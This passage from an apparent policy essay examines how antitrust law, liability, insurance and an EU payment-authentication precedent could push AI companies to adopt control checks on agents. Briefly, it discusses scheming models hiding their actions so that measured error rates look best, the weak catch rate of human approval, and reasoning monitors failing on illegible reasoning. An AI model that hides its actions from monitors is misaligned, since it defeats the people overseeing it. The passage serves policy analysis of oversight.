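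Any such agreement carries a legal risk, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

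US courts have not always accepted safety as a justification for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Courts are usually more tolerant of product standards, and weigh their benefits to customers against the harm to competition. An agreement that every agent must pass the same test before it can spend a user's money looks like a product standard. An agreement to release fewer models, or to add the same monitoring fee to every subscription, looks much more like limiting output or fixing prices. Shared rules for checks in products are therefore probably among the safer agreements AI companies could make, as long as each company sets its own prices.

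The companies' leaders differ over whether they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says companies have nobody in Europe to ask for such a waiver. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for standards on checkers. A joint pause in development is a harder case, and companies could misuse a broad exemption to avoid competing on products and prices.

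Even under a lawful agreement, companies need to know whether the others are keeping it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that conditional agreements require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they rarely do. He prefers that a company pause by itself and resume if nobody follows. That could work for a public pause in training, which others can see and copy. Other companies can't see whether a company has kept its background monitoring, so an agreement on monitoring would need outside auditors.

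### Liability and insurance

Liability lets a company choose its own checks but makes it pay for harm they fail to prevent. In the two-company example, each company would keep its control measures if it bore more than 20% of the harm, so even partial liability could be enough.

Several bills besides the SAFE AI Act would change how much harm developers pay for. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Current contracts protect third parties least. The AI LEAD Act (text on congress.wiki) would generally require anyone suing over a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable harm.

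A checker could be that alternative design. Suppose one costs $3 per user per year, including the annoyance of its false blocks, and lowers the yearly chance of a $5,000 loss by 1 in 1,000. It prevents $5 of expected harm for $3, so a court might well find it unreasonable to sell the agent without it. If the checker cost $8, the company would have a good defence. This kind of liability would encourage companies to add cheap, accurate checkers, but would put little pressure on them to add ones that annoy users more than they protect them.

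In the European Union, a revised product liability directive covers software sold after December 9, 2026. Consumers can claim for destroyed or corrupted data without proving negligence, though they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive excludes data for professional use, so someone whose agent deletes family photographs could have a claim, but a freelancer who loses client files could not.

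Some proposals would use limits on liability to encourage disclosure rather than control. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would limit developers' liability if they published information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A company could then accurately describe its weak monitoring and owe less when that monitoring failed. Disclosure might help professional users choose a better product, but it would do nothing for third parties.

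Insurers that cover liability for agent accidents could require businesses to use checks. If a business runs one million agent sessions a year, has one accident in every 10,000 sessions, and loses $5,000 per accident, its expected losses are $500,000 a year. A checker that cut accidents to one in 50,000 sessions would reduce that to $100,000. An insurer that could verify the checker could then lower the premium by up to $400,000, and the full reduction would cover the checker if it cost less than 40 cents a session. The insurer would also have the records and the motive to find out whether the business was still running the checker.

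Insurance works best when accidents are independent, so that a few bad ones don't bankrupt the insurer, but a flaw in a popular AI model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurers are therefore more likely to help with deleted files and mistaken payments than with the catastrophic failures that are the strongest reason for AI control.

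### A precedent from online payments

EU payment law is a precedent for imposing friction on every seller at once. Since September 2019 it has required strong customer authentication, meaning a buyer normally confirms an online payment with two independent proofs, such as a password and a code on their phone. Many banks and shops weren't ready, so regulators gave them until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments.

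The law exempts many low-risk payments from the check. Most payments under €30 are exempt, as are larger ones that look low-risk, up to a limit that depends on how well the payment provider prevents fraud.

| Provider's card fraud rate, by value | Largest payment that can skip the check |
|---|---|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.01% or less | €500 |

A provider that gets better at detecting fraud can therefore offer its customers less friction. This gives providers that compete on convenience a reason to invest in safety, and it seems the most useful idea to borrow for AI agents. A regulator could, for example, let an agent make purchases of up to €250 without asking if its audited rate of serious errors was below one in 100,000, and only up to €50 if the rate was higher.

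The check seems to reduce fraud. In their *Report on Payment Fraud* (2024), the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found lower fraud rates for payments with strong authentication, especially card payments. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Cross-border payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the rule probably explains only part of that difference.

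Strong authentication also led to lost sales. A 2023 study for the European Commission by the consultancy VVA and the think tank CEPS estimated that it reduced fraud by about €0.9 billion a year. The study put the value of failed transactions, including purchases that buyers gave up on, at more than €33 billion as a one-off cost. The actual loss was far smaller, because sellers lose only their profit on a failed sale, and some buyers still complete the purchase. If half of the buyers tried again or bought elsewhere, and sellers would have earned 10% on the rest, the loss would be about €1.7 billion, or less than two years of savings on fraud. That excludes the cost of building the systems, which was also large.

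The comparison with AI control fails in several ways. Strong authentication checks whether the right person is paying, which has a definite answer. A control check has to judge whether an action is what the user wanted, and the user may never have said. Banks also learn of most fraud because customers notice missing money, so regulators can set limits based on the fraud rate. Nobody may notice what a scheming model has done, in which case an agent's measured error rate would be lowest when its model was best at hiding its actions. EU law also already makes payment providers refund most unauthorised payments, which gave them a financial reason to make the checks work, while developers of AI agents bear much less of the harm.

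The precedent is therefore better evidence about overeager agents that make frequent, visible mistakes than about models with hidden aims. To catch the latter, a regulator would have to require monitoring even from companies with excellent records.

### Objections to binding everyone

Large companies can spread fixed costs more easily. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. Gogia, an analyst quoted by longform.social, warned that governance can become "a moat dressed as maturity" because the largest developers help write the templates that others inherit. A draft statute by Dean Ball describes differing state rules as a particular burden on startups and open-source communities.

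The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier, and the original FRONTIER Act tied duties to a developer's size. This works for rules about training the most advanced models, but less well for checks in products, because a small company can build an agent that can empty bank accounts. Most small companies build on a large developer's model, though, and that developer could supply the checker, much as payment processors handle authentication for small shops. A rule could then require the small company only to leave the checker on.

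Rules can also lock in a poor method. A 2025 law requiring human approval of every agent action would have mandated a practice that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A rule requiring today's monitors of written reasoning could work just as badly if future models reason in ways people can't read.

Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a result instead of a method, as the payment rules do with fraud rates. They could require a maximum miss rate on a test that independent auditors run and regularly renew, and let the company design the checker. The regulator would have to limit false blocks as well. Lehane calls for national regulation that "can evolve as the technology does", and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act say in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that their bill adapts as the technology changes. Flexible rules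 have drawbacks, because companies will lobby over each update and can't be sure what they will have to build next year. They still seem better than writing one method into law, because the checkers change every few months.

The hardest objection is that if checks make American products slower and more expensive, some customers may move to products without them, built on models beyond the law's reach. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the Trump administration had long treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle in the AI race with China.

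A law can cover every product sold in a market, wherever its developer is based, as the AI Act already does for general-purpose models. Most consumers use assistants from app stores and large websites, which regulators can reach. People who run an open model on their own computer are much harder to reach, and a rule on developers would not protect anyone from the agents these people run. Partial coverage still helps more with control than with misuse, because checks on ordinary users' agents prevent accidents in every product the law covers, while a determined attacker can switch to an unregulated model.
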